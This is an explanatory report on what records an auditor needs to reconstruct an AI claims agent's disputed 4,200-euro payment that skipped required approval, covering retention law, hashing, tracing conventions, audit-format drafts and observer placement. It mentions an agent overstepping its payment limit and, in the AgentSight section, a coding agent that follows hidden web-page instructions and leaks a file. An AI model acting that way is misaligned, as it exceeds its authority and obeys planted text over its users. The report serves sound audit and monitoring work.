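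Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, keep their records. For many years, firms that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative, a complete time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each, who was responsible where applicable, and enough information to re-create the original record. The system must also automatically verify that its storage process is complete and accurate. A senior executive or an outside party must formally commit to giving regulators access to the records.

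| | EU AI Act | 21 CFR Part 11 | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the trail | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Creation, change and deletion of records | Creation, change and deletion of records |
| Named people | Verifiers of remote biometric matches | Signers of records | Whoever made the change, where applicable |
| Protection of earlier entries | None in the logging articles | Changes must not obscure them | Original must be recoverable, or storage must prevent overwriting |
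| How long to keep it | At least six months | As long as the underlying record | Three or six years for most records |

The American rules can be this exact because other rules specify which records a firm must make. A broker-dealer has to write an order ticket for each trade, and Rule 17a-4 requires the firm to preserve it. The AI Act specifies no equivalent record for most systems.

If the insurer had followed Rule 17a-4, an auditor could probably tell whether somebody had deleted the approval from its system, because the trail would show the deletion. The trail would still not include an approval sent by email. Part 11 has another weakness for agents because it assumes human operators. If an agent changes a record through a shared software account, the trail may show the account but not the person who started the agent.

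### Duties to keep less

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead limits record-keeping. Its data minimisation principle allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and its storage limitation principle allows the organisation to keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. A full trace of an insurance claim might contain bank details, photographs of someone's home and a description of an injury, which is health data and gets extra protection. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

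The two laws conflict less than this suggests. The GDPR sets no maximum number of days for keeping personal data, and it allows an organisation to process data when a legal obligation requires it. It also requires the organisation to demonstrate its compliance, which takes records. The insurer could probably justify keeping the amount, times and approver of every large payment for several years, if it defined the purpose in advance. It would struggle to justify keeping every prompt and photograph indefinitely in case an auditor asked for them. Customers can request erasure, but exceptions include data the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim.

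Contracts can also reduce the records available to an auditor. Some model providers offer zero data retention, under which they process a customer's prompt, return the answer and store neither. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept business customers' API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but let approved customers opt out. Zero retention is good for privacy, but it removes the outside copy that an auditor could compare with the insurer's trace.

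Courts can order an organisation to keep data it would otherwise delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles, argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI, which normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order would override its privacy commitments to users, but the district judge upheld it in June. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

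OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from some accounts that the publishers had identified. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The episode shows that a written retention period can be an unreliable guide to what an auditor will find. Years of data may exist despite a 30-day policy because a court ordered the company to keep it, or there may be nothing to find under a six-month policy because the content was never stored.

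### Hiding content without losing the evidence

Redaction means removing or masking sensitive parts of a record, either before the system stores it or when someone later asks to see it. Redacting before storage protects people better because the insurer never holds the sensitive data and so cannot have it stolen, but errors are permanent. If the software mistakes a claim number for a telephone number and masks it, nobody can restore the link between the approval and the payment. Redacting at disclosure keeps the original available for a dispute but leaves the insurer with more personal data to protect.

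Storing the log and the content separately is often a better compromise. The insurer could keep a short log with the claim number, the amount, the times and a code for the approver, and put letters, photographs and full prompts in another store with tighter access and earlier deletion. Each log entry would hold a reference to the content and a fingerprint, a short string calculated from the content that would come out differently if the content were altered. After the insurer deletes a photograph, an auditor can still see from the log that the agent opened a particular file at 10:02, but not what the file contained, so any field that a rule depends on belongs in the log.

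Fingerprints are less private than they look. Software calculates one with a hash function H, which always gives the same result for the same input and which nobody can practically run backwards. For a sensitive value v, the log would store

h = H(v)

Someone who has the fingerprint h can try to recover v by guessing. There are only a million possible payments up to 10,000 euros, counted in cents, and an ordinary computer can calculate all their fingerprints within seconds and find the one that matches h. Dates of birth are even easier to guess, because a century has fewer than 37,000 days. A long letter usually has too many possible versions to guess, but a standard form with a single blank for the diagnosis has few enough to try them all.

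The remedy is to combine each value with a long random number r before calculating the fingerprint:

h = H(r ‖ v)

Here ‖ means joining the two. If r has 128 random bits, an attacker who doesn't know it has to search about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each guess at v. The insurer stores r with the original content, away from the log. To prove later what v was, the insurer gives the auditor r and v, and the auditor recalculates h. If the insurer deletes r and v, the fingerprint can no longer be used to learn anything useful about v.

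A fresh random number for each entry prevents two entries about the same person from matching, so an auditor could not tell whether one manager had approved forty payments or forty managers had approved one each. A secret key shared across all entries preserves those matches, but anyone who obtains the key can start guessing again. The insurer can also preserve the matches by using arbitrary codes such as "manager 17" and keeping the list of names under separate control. As long as the insurer holds the list or the key, it must treat the coded records as personal data under the GDPR.

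### Who may see the raw traces

Public authorities have the clearest right to see logs. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a provider must give an authority access to the logs it controls when the authority makes a reasoned request, and the authority must keep the information confidential. Deployers must also cooperate with authorities. The 2026 amendment gives stronger powers to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office enforces the Act for certain systems, mainly those whose model and application come from the same company or group. It can enter business premises, copy records and appoint independent outside auditors. It can also order a company to retain the data needed to assess its compliance, so that the data is not deleted during an investigation. A national authority, rather than the AI Office, would normally supervise the insurer.

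The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, so the customer in the disputed claim could probably obtain parts of the trace. That right does not cover other customers' claims, so the customer could not use it to check how often the insurer skipped approval.

The Act gives an outside auditor hired by the insurer no general right to the logs, so the auditor's access depends on the contract. The Act also does not always require an outside assessment before a system goes on the market. Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most Annex III uses, although Fortune (2026) reported that high-risk uses such as loan underwriting must undergo an external one. The recitals of the 2026 amendment mention only biometric systems among the Annex III uses that outside assessment bodies currently cover. A health insurance pricing system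 could therefore enter service before anyone outside the company has read its logs.

Proposals for auditing the leading AI developers go much further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which the non-profit institute AVERI released at its launch, defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It argues against relying on public disclosure because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes four assurance levels, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. An auditor at the top level could hardly rely on extracts that the company had chosen. By comparison, Fortune noted that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers of models that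 could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing, but evaluators can test a model thoroughly without seeing what it did for real customers.

Giving auditors deep access is risky because raw traces may contain passwords, trade secrets and personal data. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that lists the risks of each type of access and ways to reduce them. Internal auditors face the same problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats access to sensitive information as one of four basic design choices, alongside scope, frequency and whether to use the company's own staff. These proposals concern companies that develop the most advanced models, but an insurer's auditor also has to weigh access against risk, on a smaller scale.

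Redaction can easily spoil an audit. If the insurer replaces the amounts with a label such as "above 1,000 euros", the auditor has to trust the software that assigned it. Small error rates also matter. Suppose every large payment had a proper approval, but the redaction software wrongly masked the claim number in 1% of cases, making them undecidable. If an auditor draws 59 payments and counts undecidable cases as failures, the probability of finding no failures is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, so the insurer would fail the test about 45% of the time because of its redaction software alone.

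A workable arrangement is to give the auditor redacted records for all 2,000 large payments and raw traces for 59 that the auditor picks at random. The auditor could read the raw traces in a secure room at the insurer's offices and take no copies. The auditor could also test the redaction by comparing each raw trace with its redacted version. If all 59 pairs agreed, the auditor could claim with 95% confidence that redaction had distorted fewer than 5% of the records, provided the insurer had not known in advance which traces the auditor would choose.

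## The records to ask for

Even the complete raw traces would lack much of the evidence about the 4,200-euro payment. People at the insurer chose the agent's model, set its limits and approved its release months before the claim arrived, using other systems. A full request therefore covers three groups of records: how the insurer developed and released the agent, which configuration was live when the claim came in, and what happened during the run.

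### Development and release

For a company that trains models, these records cover the sources and licences of the training data, how engineers filtered it, the dataset version and settings behind each training run, and the evaluation results that justified release. The insurer did not train its model, so it cannot produce training records, but it can produce records of its choice of model. These include the exact model and version, how the insurer obtained it, the licence restrictions, the provider's documentation, and the uses the insurer intended or ruled out.

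Ojewale and colleagues set out what to record at each stage, from training data to incident response. They treat the choice of a model as a decision that needs a named owner, because the insurer inherits the limitations and contract terms that come with it.

Organisations usually adapt a model before using it, either by training it further on their own data or by adding prompts and tools to an unchanged model. In both cases the trail should link the exact inputs to the exact version they produced and to that version's tests. The scope of the tests matters as much as the scores. If the insurer's testers tried the agent only on claims below 1,000 euros, a pass rate of 99% would be no evidence of how it handles approvals.

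Under this scheme, approvals, waivers and attestations have their own records, instead of being kept in emails or in notes on a technical event. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or under stated conditions. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each record lists the decision's owner, the reason, the models or deployments it applies to, any constraints, and the supporting documents.

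Separate records are useful because an auditor has to establish who authorised a change and on what conditions, as well as what changed. A deployment log can show that version 2.4 of the claims agent went live on 3 March, but not whether anyone had the authority to release it. Decisions can also lapse without any technical event. Suppose the insurer's risk committee waived the 1,000-euro rule for 30 days after a storm, and the agent paid 4,200 euros on day 45. The software did not change when the waiver expired, so only the waiver's own record, with its end date, would show that the rule applied again.

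Ojewale and colleagues collect events with emitters, small pieces of code attached to tools that engineers already use. An emitter in the training software records the start and end of a run, its settings and its results. Others record releases, configuration changes and requests to the running service. Managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a short form that saves to the same log. Events carry common identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can filter the log to one deployment and see whether approval came before release. An industry could also agree on a stricter profile, such as one that requires an approval record before any deployment.

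An open-source library implements part of the scheme, which shows that engineers can add it to existing software with little new code. The scheme has yet to be tried in real organisations. In the library, whoever fills in the form supplies the owner's name, so an auditor would also want evidence, such as a login record, that the named manager made the decision. The paper also cautions that a trail can show the order of events without showing that one caused another.

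### The configuration at the time

The configuration includes the model version, prompts, generation settings (such as those controlling how varied the answers are), available tools, permissions, retrieval index and automatic safeguards. Ojewale and colleagues ask for enough detail to understand the context of the system's behaviour and to tell when a change in configuration could plausibly explain a change in results, but not for every low-level setting.

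Permissions need particular care because limits may be set in several places. The insurer might use the prompt to instruct the agent to seek approval for payments above 1,000 euros, while the payment tool accepts any amount and the vendor's account settings allow up to 50,000. Because the model may fail to follow the prompt, the auditor needs the limits that were set in the tool and the vendor account that day, and a list of the people who could change them.

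A retrieval index is a searchable copy of the documents an agent can consult. If the insurer rebuilt the index after changing its policy wording, the same search could return different passages than before. The auditor needs the version of each document the agent read, or a fingerprint to compare with a saved copy, because somebody may have since replaced the text under the same document name or number.

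The auditor needs a history of configuration changes with times, because the insurer's current settings show only the configuration on the day of the audit. Even this history may not be enough if the insurer releases changes gradually. If 10% of claims go to a new prompt and 90% to the old one, the auditor can't tell from the time of a claim which prompt handled it, so the record of each run has to include the prompt's version.

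### The run

For the run, the auditor needs the claim as the agent received it, the passages it retrieved, and the arguments and result of each tool call. Arguments are the values the agent passes to a tool, such as the amount to pay and the account to pay it into. The auditor also needs records of failed attempts. If one payment request timed out and a second succeeded, the vendor may have acted on both, and a record of only the last attempt would hide a double payment.

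Records of rule checks should include the checks that an action passed. If the insurer logs only refusals, a missing refusal could mean either that the software checked the 4,200-euro payment and allowed it or that it never ran the check. The record should also contain the rule's version and the values compared, because a check that misread the amount as 420 euros would have applied the rule correctly to the wrong figure.

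When one agent delegates a task to another, the auditor needs a record of the task, the permissions granted for it, and the answer returned. The record of a human approval should identify the approver, the time, the claim and the amount. If a manager approved 2,400 euros and the agent paid 4,200, a record containing only the word "approved" would not show the difference.

The final effect is whatever changed outside the system. An "accepted" reply from the vendor's software means the vendor has received the request, but a bank may still reject the transfer an hour later. The insurer's trace will have ended by then, so evidence of the final effect usually has to come from the vendor or the bank.

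Nian and colleagues object that Ojewale and colleagues' scheme leaves out what an agent does at run time, and they are largely right. The scheme includes events for requests, responses and triggered safeguards, and it calls for links between a model's outputs and the decisions they influence. But it defines no event for a tool call, a retry or a delegation, and the library's component for live services records mainly fingerprints of requests and responses. The insurer could adopt the library and still have no readable record of the payment. It could extend the format with a payment event and require an approval record with the same claim number, but it would have to design both itself.

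### What an OpenTelemetry trace contains

Tracing software can supply much of the missing detail about a run, depending on its settings. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are a shared list of field names for spans that describe model calls, document searches, tool calls and agents. Each field has one of four requirement levels. Software must record required fields, and conditionally required fields when the stated condition holds. It should normally record recommended fields, and should record opt-in fields only if a user switches them on.

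The table below summarises OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and, in the last row, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Every span also has identifiers and start and end times.

| Span | Required | Required under a condition | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Type of operation, provider | Model requested, conversation identifier, error type | Model that answered, response identifier, generation settings, token counts, reason the model stopped | Instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
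| Document search | Type of operation | Data source, provider, model requested, error type | Server address | Search text, documents retrieved |
| Tool call | Type of operation | Error type | Tool name, tool type, description, call identifier | Arguments, result |
| Running an agent | Type of operation, provider | Agent's name, identifier and version, conversation identifier, data source | Model that answered, generation settings, token counts | Instructions and messages |

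The opt-in column contains most of what the auditor of the 4,200-euro payment needs. The amount and the payee are tool-call arguments, which are opt-in, so a payment span can omit both and still follow the conventions fully. The trace may also have no payment span at all, because application code often runs tools directly, where automatic tracing may miss them, and OpenTelemetry only encourages developers to add those spans by hand.

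The model fields have a similar weakness. The field for the requested model may hold a general name such as "gpt-4", while the field for the model that answered holds a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". An auditor wants the dated version, but the field that holds it is only recommended. The provider field can also be wrong, because several companies offer models through the same interface and the tracing software records a best guess.

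Tracing software should not record instructions, prompts or outputs by default, because they are often large and may contain personal data. A company can choose to record them on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable where volumes are manageable and privacy rules are met or do not apply, as in testing. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also defines an opt-in event that can hold inputs and outputs independently of the trace.

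With the separate store, the insurer could keep the text of every model call while keeping only one trace in a hundred. If the insurer installs the upload function that the conventions describe, the tracing software should call it for every model call, whether or not trace sampling keeps the span. However, the function puts its reference to the text on the span, so the references for the other 99 traces are lost. The insurer would therefore need to store the trace identifier or claim number with the text itself. The conventions have no common format for the references yet. They also allow software to filter or shorten messages, so an auditor should ask whether the stored text is complete.

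OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no field for an approver, a permission or the result of a rule check, so switching on every field would still leave gaps. Its evaluation fields, with labels such as "pass" and "fail", are meant for scoring a model's responses, though a developer could perhaps use them for rule checks. Developers can also add their own fields, but an auditor then has to learn each company's names and meanings.

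The conventions are also unstable. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry marks them as "Development" and moved them in June 2026 to their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August. Names have already changed. The provider field, once "gen_ai.system", is now "gen_ai.provider.name". Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep using its old conventions unless a user opts in to the new ones, so two services at the insurer could record the same fact under different names. A search for one name would miss records stored under the other without producing an error.

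Support also varies by model provider. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes the tracing library for OpenAI's models as the most mature, while community libraries cover Anthropic's models and Amazon's Bedrock service. An auditor should therefore ask which libraries the insurer used, which version of the conventions those libraries followed, and which opt-in fields were turned on at the time of the payment.

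### The disputed payment in two records

The simplified trace of the 640-euro claim showed the amount beside the payment. With default settings, the trace of the 4,200-euro claim would probably show much less. The next table, which uses invented identifiers, compares that trace with the record an auditor needs.

| | Ordinary trace | Auditor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Trace 9b07 | Trace 9b07, claim 31877 |
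| Agent | Claims agent, version 2.4 | The same, plus the release approval and the payment limits then in force |
| Documents | Data source "policies" | The version of the customer's policy and the passages retrieved |
| Damage estimate | Call to second agent, 6.1 seconds | The task, the photographs used and the estimate returned |
| Rule check | Nothing | Whether the check ran, the rule's version, the amount it compared and the result |
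| Approval | Nothing | Approver, time, claim number and amount approved, or an explicit "none" |
| Payment | Tool "pay_claim", 2.2 seconds, no error | 4,200 euros, the payee, the vendor's reference and every attempt |
| Effect | Nothing | Confirmation from the vendor or bank that the money moved, and how many times |

An engineer would find nothing wrong with the ordinary trace. Every step finished quickly and without error, because the software processes a payment that skips approval like any other payment. Unlike a missing entry, an explicit "none" in the approval row would show that the system had no approval when it paid, provided the software wrote it correctly.

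Some of the missing items exist elsewhere in the insurer's systems or outside them. The following table lists the record that would answer each of the auditor's questions and the most likely place to find it.

| Auditor's question | Record needed | In an ordinary trace? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who released this version, and with what limits? | Release approval and any waivers | No | Change-management system, committee minutes, email |
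| What had the insurer tested? | Test cases, results and known limitations | No | Experiment tracker, provider's documentation |
| Which model answered? | Exact model version | Usually | Provider's usage records |
| What were the agent's instructions? | Prompt text and version | Only if switched on | Code repository, configuration history |
| What could the agent do? | Tools, permissions and payment limits that day | At most the tool list, if switched on | Access-control system, vendor's account settings |
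| What did the agent read? | Version and text of each document | At most a list of documents, if switched on | Document store and its version history |
| How much did it pay, and to whom? | Tool arguments and result | Only if switched on | Vendor's statement, bank records |
| Did anyone approve the payment? | Approver, time, claim and amount | No standard field | Approval system, email, manager's calendar |
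| Did that person have the authority? | List of approvers and their limits that day | No | Personnel records, delegation policy |

Most of these sources have their own clocks and identifiers. The vendor may record the payment only under its own reference number, and an email may mention a customer's name but no claim number. The insurer can make matching much easier by passing the claim number to every system that handles the claim, including the vendor's. Otherwise, an auditor might have to match a payment to an email by amount and date, which is unreliable if two customers received 4,200 euros in the same week.

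### Proposals for a common format

Several people have proposed formats for audits of agents. One is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft on the site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can post a draft there. The IETF's page for the March 2026 version lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream or intended status, although Sharif intends it to become a standard. A revision followed on 19 August and expires on 19 February 2027. It is still one person's proposal, and the IETF tells readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

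Each record in the draft has twelve required fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The seven types of action are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations to a person or a higher authority, errors, and lifecycle events such as startup. The format therefore has standard places for refusals, delegation and requests for human approval, which makes it a better starting point for an audit than OpenTelemetry's conventions.

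An auditor needs to know when each record was written, because a record written after an action cannot prove that any check took place beforehand. For systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, the draft requires a record of the authorisation before any action that moves money, and a record of the result afterwards. The insurer's claims agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the insurer could follow the draft and still record the payment only after making it.

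In the disputed case, an escalation record would show that the agent referred the payment to a manager, but none of the seven types covers the manager's answer. An optional field describes how a person intervened in an action or overrode it, and the insurer could perhaps stretch it to include a simple approval. Sharif also bars raw inputs and outputs from the log and records tool arguments only as fingerprints. An auditor could not see the 4,200 euros in the log, and would need the original arguments from another system to apply the 1,000-euro rule. The format adds no random number to these fingerprints, so someone could still guess short or predictable contents.

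The draft's references to law and standards also need checking. The August version still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the AI Act applies in full, although the EU had already postponed the high-risk duties. It describes ISO/IEC 24970, the forthcoming logging standard, as a standard on lifecycle processes.

Another draft on the IETF site proposes an architecture that links a user's intent to the delegation, authorisation and execution of a task, because existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events without consistently representing how they connect. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), also an individual proposal, addresses whether an agent's recorded output is faithful. With several competing drafts and no agreed standard, an auditor cannot expect two companies to use the same format.

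The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a May meeting of AI researchers, companies and governments, gives principles rather than field names. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing risk. The report places it under design and development, alongside traceable identity and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs. Human oversight is a separate principle, under operation and monitoring, but the auditor of the 4,200-euro payment needs evidence of both, because the disputed approval is an act of oversight that the log should have captured.

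Bengio and colleagues also note that some practices are more mature than others, and that those for multi-agent systems and agrecent supply chains are still being researched. Responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. The insurer's case involves both difficulties, since a second agent estimated the damage and an outside vendor moved the money.

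### Evidence of unfair treatment

A complaint about discrimination would need different records. Suppose a customer alleges that the agent refuses valid claims from an ethnic minority more often than valid claims from other people. A trace might reveal direct discrimination, for example if the prompt told the agent to distrust claims from certain districts. More often, each trace would look reasonable on its own. To test the allegation, an auditor would need to compare many claims and know each customer's ethnic group and the correct decision on each claim.

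An invented example shows why. The agent handles 1,000 claims from each of two groups and refuses 80 from group A and 120 from group B. It refuses every invalid claim, so its only mistakes are refusals of valid ones. The table gives two possible explanations for why group B has more refusals.

| | Group A | Group B, if more claims were invalid | Group B, if the agent made more mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
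| Claims refused | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Refused claims that were invalid | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Refused claims that were valid | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| All valid claims | 940 | 900 | 940 |
| Share of valid claims refused | 2.1% | 2.2% | 6.4% |

If more of group B's claims were invalid, the agent treated valid claims from the two groups almost equally. If the agent instead made more mistakes on group B's claims, it refused valid claims from that group about three times as often. Traces alone could not distinguish these explanations, because they contain the agent's assessment of each claim but not whether the claim was valid. The auditor would need outcomes, such as the findings of a human assessor who inspected a random sample of the refused claims. Successful appeals would be weaker evidence, since some groups may be less likely to appeal.

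Ojewale and colleagues note that outside audits and investigations have been central to revealing discrimination by AI systems, usually with little access to internal logs. They cite, for example, a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The researchers compared its risk scores with patients' race and later health, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm used the predicted cost of care as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Even an accurate log of every score would not have shown the disparity or its cause, but development records could have shown that the designers chose cost as the target.

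The insurer's traces are unlikely to contain customers' ethnicity, and data protection law gives good reasons to keep it out of them. An auditor could ask for a separate, tightly controlled dataset that links claim numbers to customers' voluntary survey answers about ethnicity. Customers who answer may differ from those who don't, so the auditor should compare the two groups' claim refusal rates. The dataset should also cover customers who started a claim and gave up, perhaps because the agent kept asking for more documents. Their claims were never refused, so a comparison of refusal rates would leave them out.

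## Choosing how to observe the system

Release approvals and test results usually exist whether or not anyone expects an audit, but the details of a run, such as the amount, the payee and the outcome of a rule check, survive only if the insurer has installed a component to record them. This component, called an observer, records what an application does without deciding what it may do. The insurer can place an observer at several points in its systems. The placement affects how much an auditor can later establish about the 4,200-euro payment, and it can also affect the agent, because recording takes time and computing power.

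### Leaving the agent undisturbed

An observer should not slow the application down or crash it. OpenTelemetry says its tracing libraries should by default neither block the application nor use unlimited memory, though it accepts that some overhead is inevitable. A library must also keep its own errors from spreading into the running application, although a misconfigured library is allowed to stop the application from starting. These rules give the application priority over a complete record. When storage is slow, a library that can neither wait nor keep accumulating data has to discard some of it, so a payment may go through without its span being recorded.

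An observer can do serious harm even if it uses few resources itself. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains how a new monitoring service disrupted all of the company's services for more than four hours on 11 December 2024. The service made every machine in OpenAI's clusters send demanding requests to the software that controls the cluster, and each request took more work to handle in larger clusters. Engineers had checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not the load it would put on the control software, and their test cluster was too small to reveal the problem. They found the cause within minutes but could not quickly remove the service, because they needed the overloaded control software to do so. An insurer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale with an observer that searches the claims database after every step.

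An observer should also leave the application's decisions unchanged, which is harder to check. Gait (1985), in *A debugger for concurrent programs*, described the probe effect, in which a debugging tool may hide the faults it is meant to find. These faults occur when processes running at the same time reach a step in the wrong order, and any tool that slows one process can change that order. Gait planted such faults in test programs and found that the debugger could still locate them, so the probe effect does not always hide faults.

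The insurer's agent could have a fault of this kind. Suppose a separate program takes 300 milliseconds to place a hold on any claim that needs approval, and the agent pays unless it finds a hold. If the agent reaches the payment step after 250 milliseconds, it pays without approval. If detailed recording slows the agent by 100 milliseconds, the hold arrives first, and the fault disappears whenever engineers turn on recording to look for it.

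The probe effect can also bias trace sampling. If the insurer picks one claim in a hundred in advance and records only those in detail, the month's 400 traces will contain no unapproved payments from this fault, however many occur among the other 39,600 claims. Randomly chosen traces are a fair sample only if recording does not change how the system processes the claims.

One remedy is to record with so little overhead that the recorder can be left on. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey (1987), in *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay*, wanted a recorder that could run during every execution, because nobody can predict which execution will need examining. An early version roughly tripled the running time of a test program on 64 processors, largely because it logged every time a process looked for a message and found none. Logging only the successful checks cut the overhead to below 1%,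 although the researchers later doubted some of the data and thought the improvement was smaller than it appeared in their graph.

Ronsse and De Bosschere, in *Non-intrusive on-the-fly data race detection using execution replay*, similarly argue that their recorder is efficient enough to leave on all the time. Every run is then recorded, so there are no unrecorded runs that could behave differently. The insurer could likewise record every claim in the same way and discard unwanted traces afterwards.

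Timing can affect a language model's behaviour in another way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next piece of text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which builds on that work, names varying batch sizes as the largest cause. A batch is a group of requests, often from different users, that a computer processes together. Its size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and the order matters because computers round their results. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first.

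*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a model's reasoning can lead to different chains of thought. An observer that delayed a request by a few milliseconds could therefore move it into another batch and change the answer. This is probably a minor concern for an auditor, because ordinary network delays have the same effect and there is no obvious reason a different batch would make the agent more or less likely to skip an approval.

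### Four places to record

The insurer's developers can put recording code inside the application, either by writing it themselves or by installing a library that adds it automatically. The code can read the application's variables, so it can record that a payment of 4,200 euros belongs to claim 31877 and that the approver field is empty. Recording from any other position makes it harder to capture what an action means to the business.

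However, the code records only what passes through the parts of the application it covers. If an agent runs a script, the trace may show a successful tool call named "run script" but not the files the script changed. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds that such code needs constant updates as agent frameworks change. An auditor who relies on this code has to trust the developers who wrote it. If the agent can run arbitrary commands, the auditor also needs evidence that the agent could not alter the code that records it.

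A gateway is a server between the application and the model. Every prompt and answer passes through it, so it can record them for many agents at once, even if different teams built the agents with different frameworks. In the sample trace of the 640-euro claim, a gateway would capture the three model calls, as well as the policy documents and photographs if the application included them in later prompts. It would record the model's request to pay but not the result, because the agent sent nothing to the model after the payment.

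*ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system for running and controlling agents that combines a gateway with other checks. The gateway scans prompts and answers, while a separate hook intercepts each tool call before it runs. For some applications, the system can perform the gateway's checks inside the program instead, which avoids an extra trip across the network. A gateway sits in the path of every model call, so even one that only records will stop the agent if it fails, unless the insurer has arranged another route. The auditor then has to establish that no agent used that route to reach the model unrecorded.

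The insurer can also place probes in the operating system, which starts programs, opens files and makes network connections on the application's behalf. These probes can capture the effects of a script that the application's own trace leaves out. By themselves, they record low-level events, such as a connection to the vendor's address at 09:58, but not the reason for the connection. They also miss work on other machines. If the approval system runs on its own server, a probe on the agent's machine might record only an encrypted exchange with that server. The insurer cannot install probes on machines that another company runs. The auditor also has to trust each machine's administrators, who can remove the probes.

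The last position is outside the insurer, in the records of the services the agent uses. The payment vendor can list the payments it received, and the model provider may have records of the model calls. These records place no extra load on the agent, and the insurer's engineers cannot edit them at the source. They cover only what reached the service, so a payment that the insurer's software blocked would not appear on the vendor's list.

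Nian and colleagues say partial records are normal in systems that several organisations run together. People copy an agent's output into emails, reports and ticketing systems, which often strip out the information about how the agent produced it. One of the paper's open problems is how several parties could combine their partial traces into one verdict without any of them holding the full record.

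### Connecting the model's answers to the system's actions

Recordings from two positions are more useful if an auditor can connect them. AgentSight links an agent's model traffic to operating system events without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) after checking that they will finish and will not corrupt memory.

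Agents normally encrypt their traffic with the model provider, so a network probe would capture only encrypted data. AgentSight instead attaches probes to the functions that applications call to encrypt and decrypt data. It copies prompts just before encryption and answers just after decryption. Other probes record when a program starts another program, opens a file or makes a connection. To limit the volume of data, AgentSight keeps only events from the agent and from programs that the agent started, directly or indirectly.

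AgentSight then links the model's answers to these events. It traces programs back to the agent that started them, directly or through other programs, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of an answer, and checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the answer reappear in the events. A second language model reads the linked trace and gives an assessment with a confidence score. In one test, a coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and leaked a file. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. Other tests involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that delayed one another's work.

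AgentSight cannot always establish causes from the three kinds of clue, although Zheng and colleagues say it does so "definitively". Suppose one program at the insurer handles two claims at once and connects to the payment vendor for both within the same half-second. The family tree and the vendor's address are the same for both claims, so neither would show which answer led to which payment. An auditor should treat these links as leads and give the second model's assessment less weight than the recorded events.

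The researchers measured the overhead by running Claude Code, a coding agent, on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. Studying a code repository took 132.33 seconds with AgentSight and 127.98 without it, an overhead of 3.4%. Writing code took 23.64 seconds instead of 22.54 (4.9%), and compiling a repository took 92.72 instead of 92.40 (0.4%). The paper's headline figure of "less than 3%" is the average of the three percentages, 2.9%, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. Three runs are few for an agent whose working time varies, and the paper does not report how much the runs differed.

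### Following a job that runs hours later

AgentSight depends on actions happening soon after a model's answer and coming from the agent or its descendants. Some actions meet neither condition. For example, the insurer's agent might write a payment instruction to a file in the afternoon for a scheduled job to send at midnight. The operating system's scheduler starts that job, so the job is not a descendant of the agent, and the delay is far longer than half a second.

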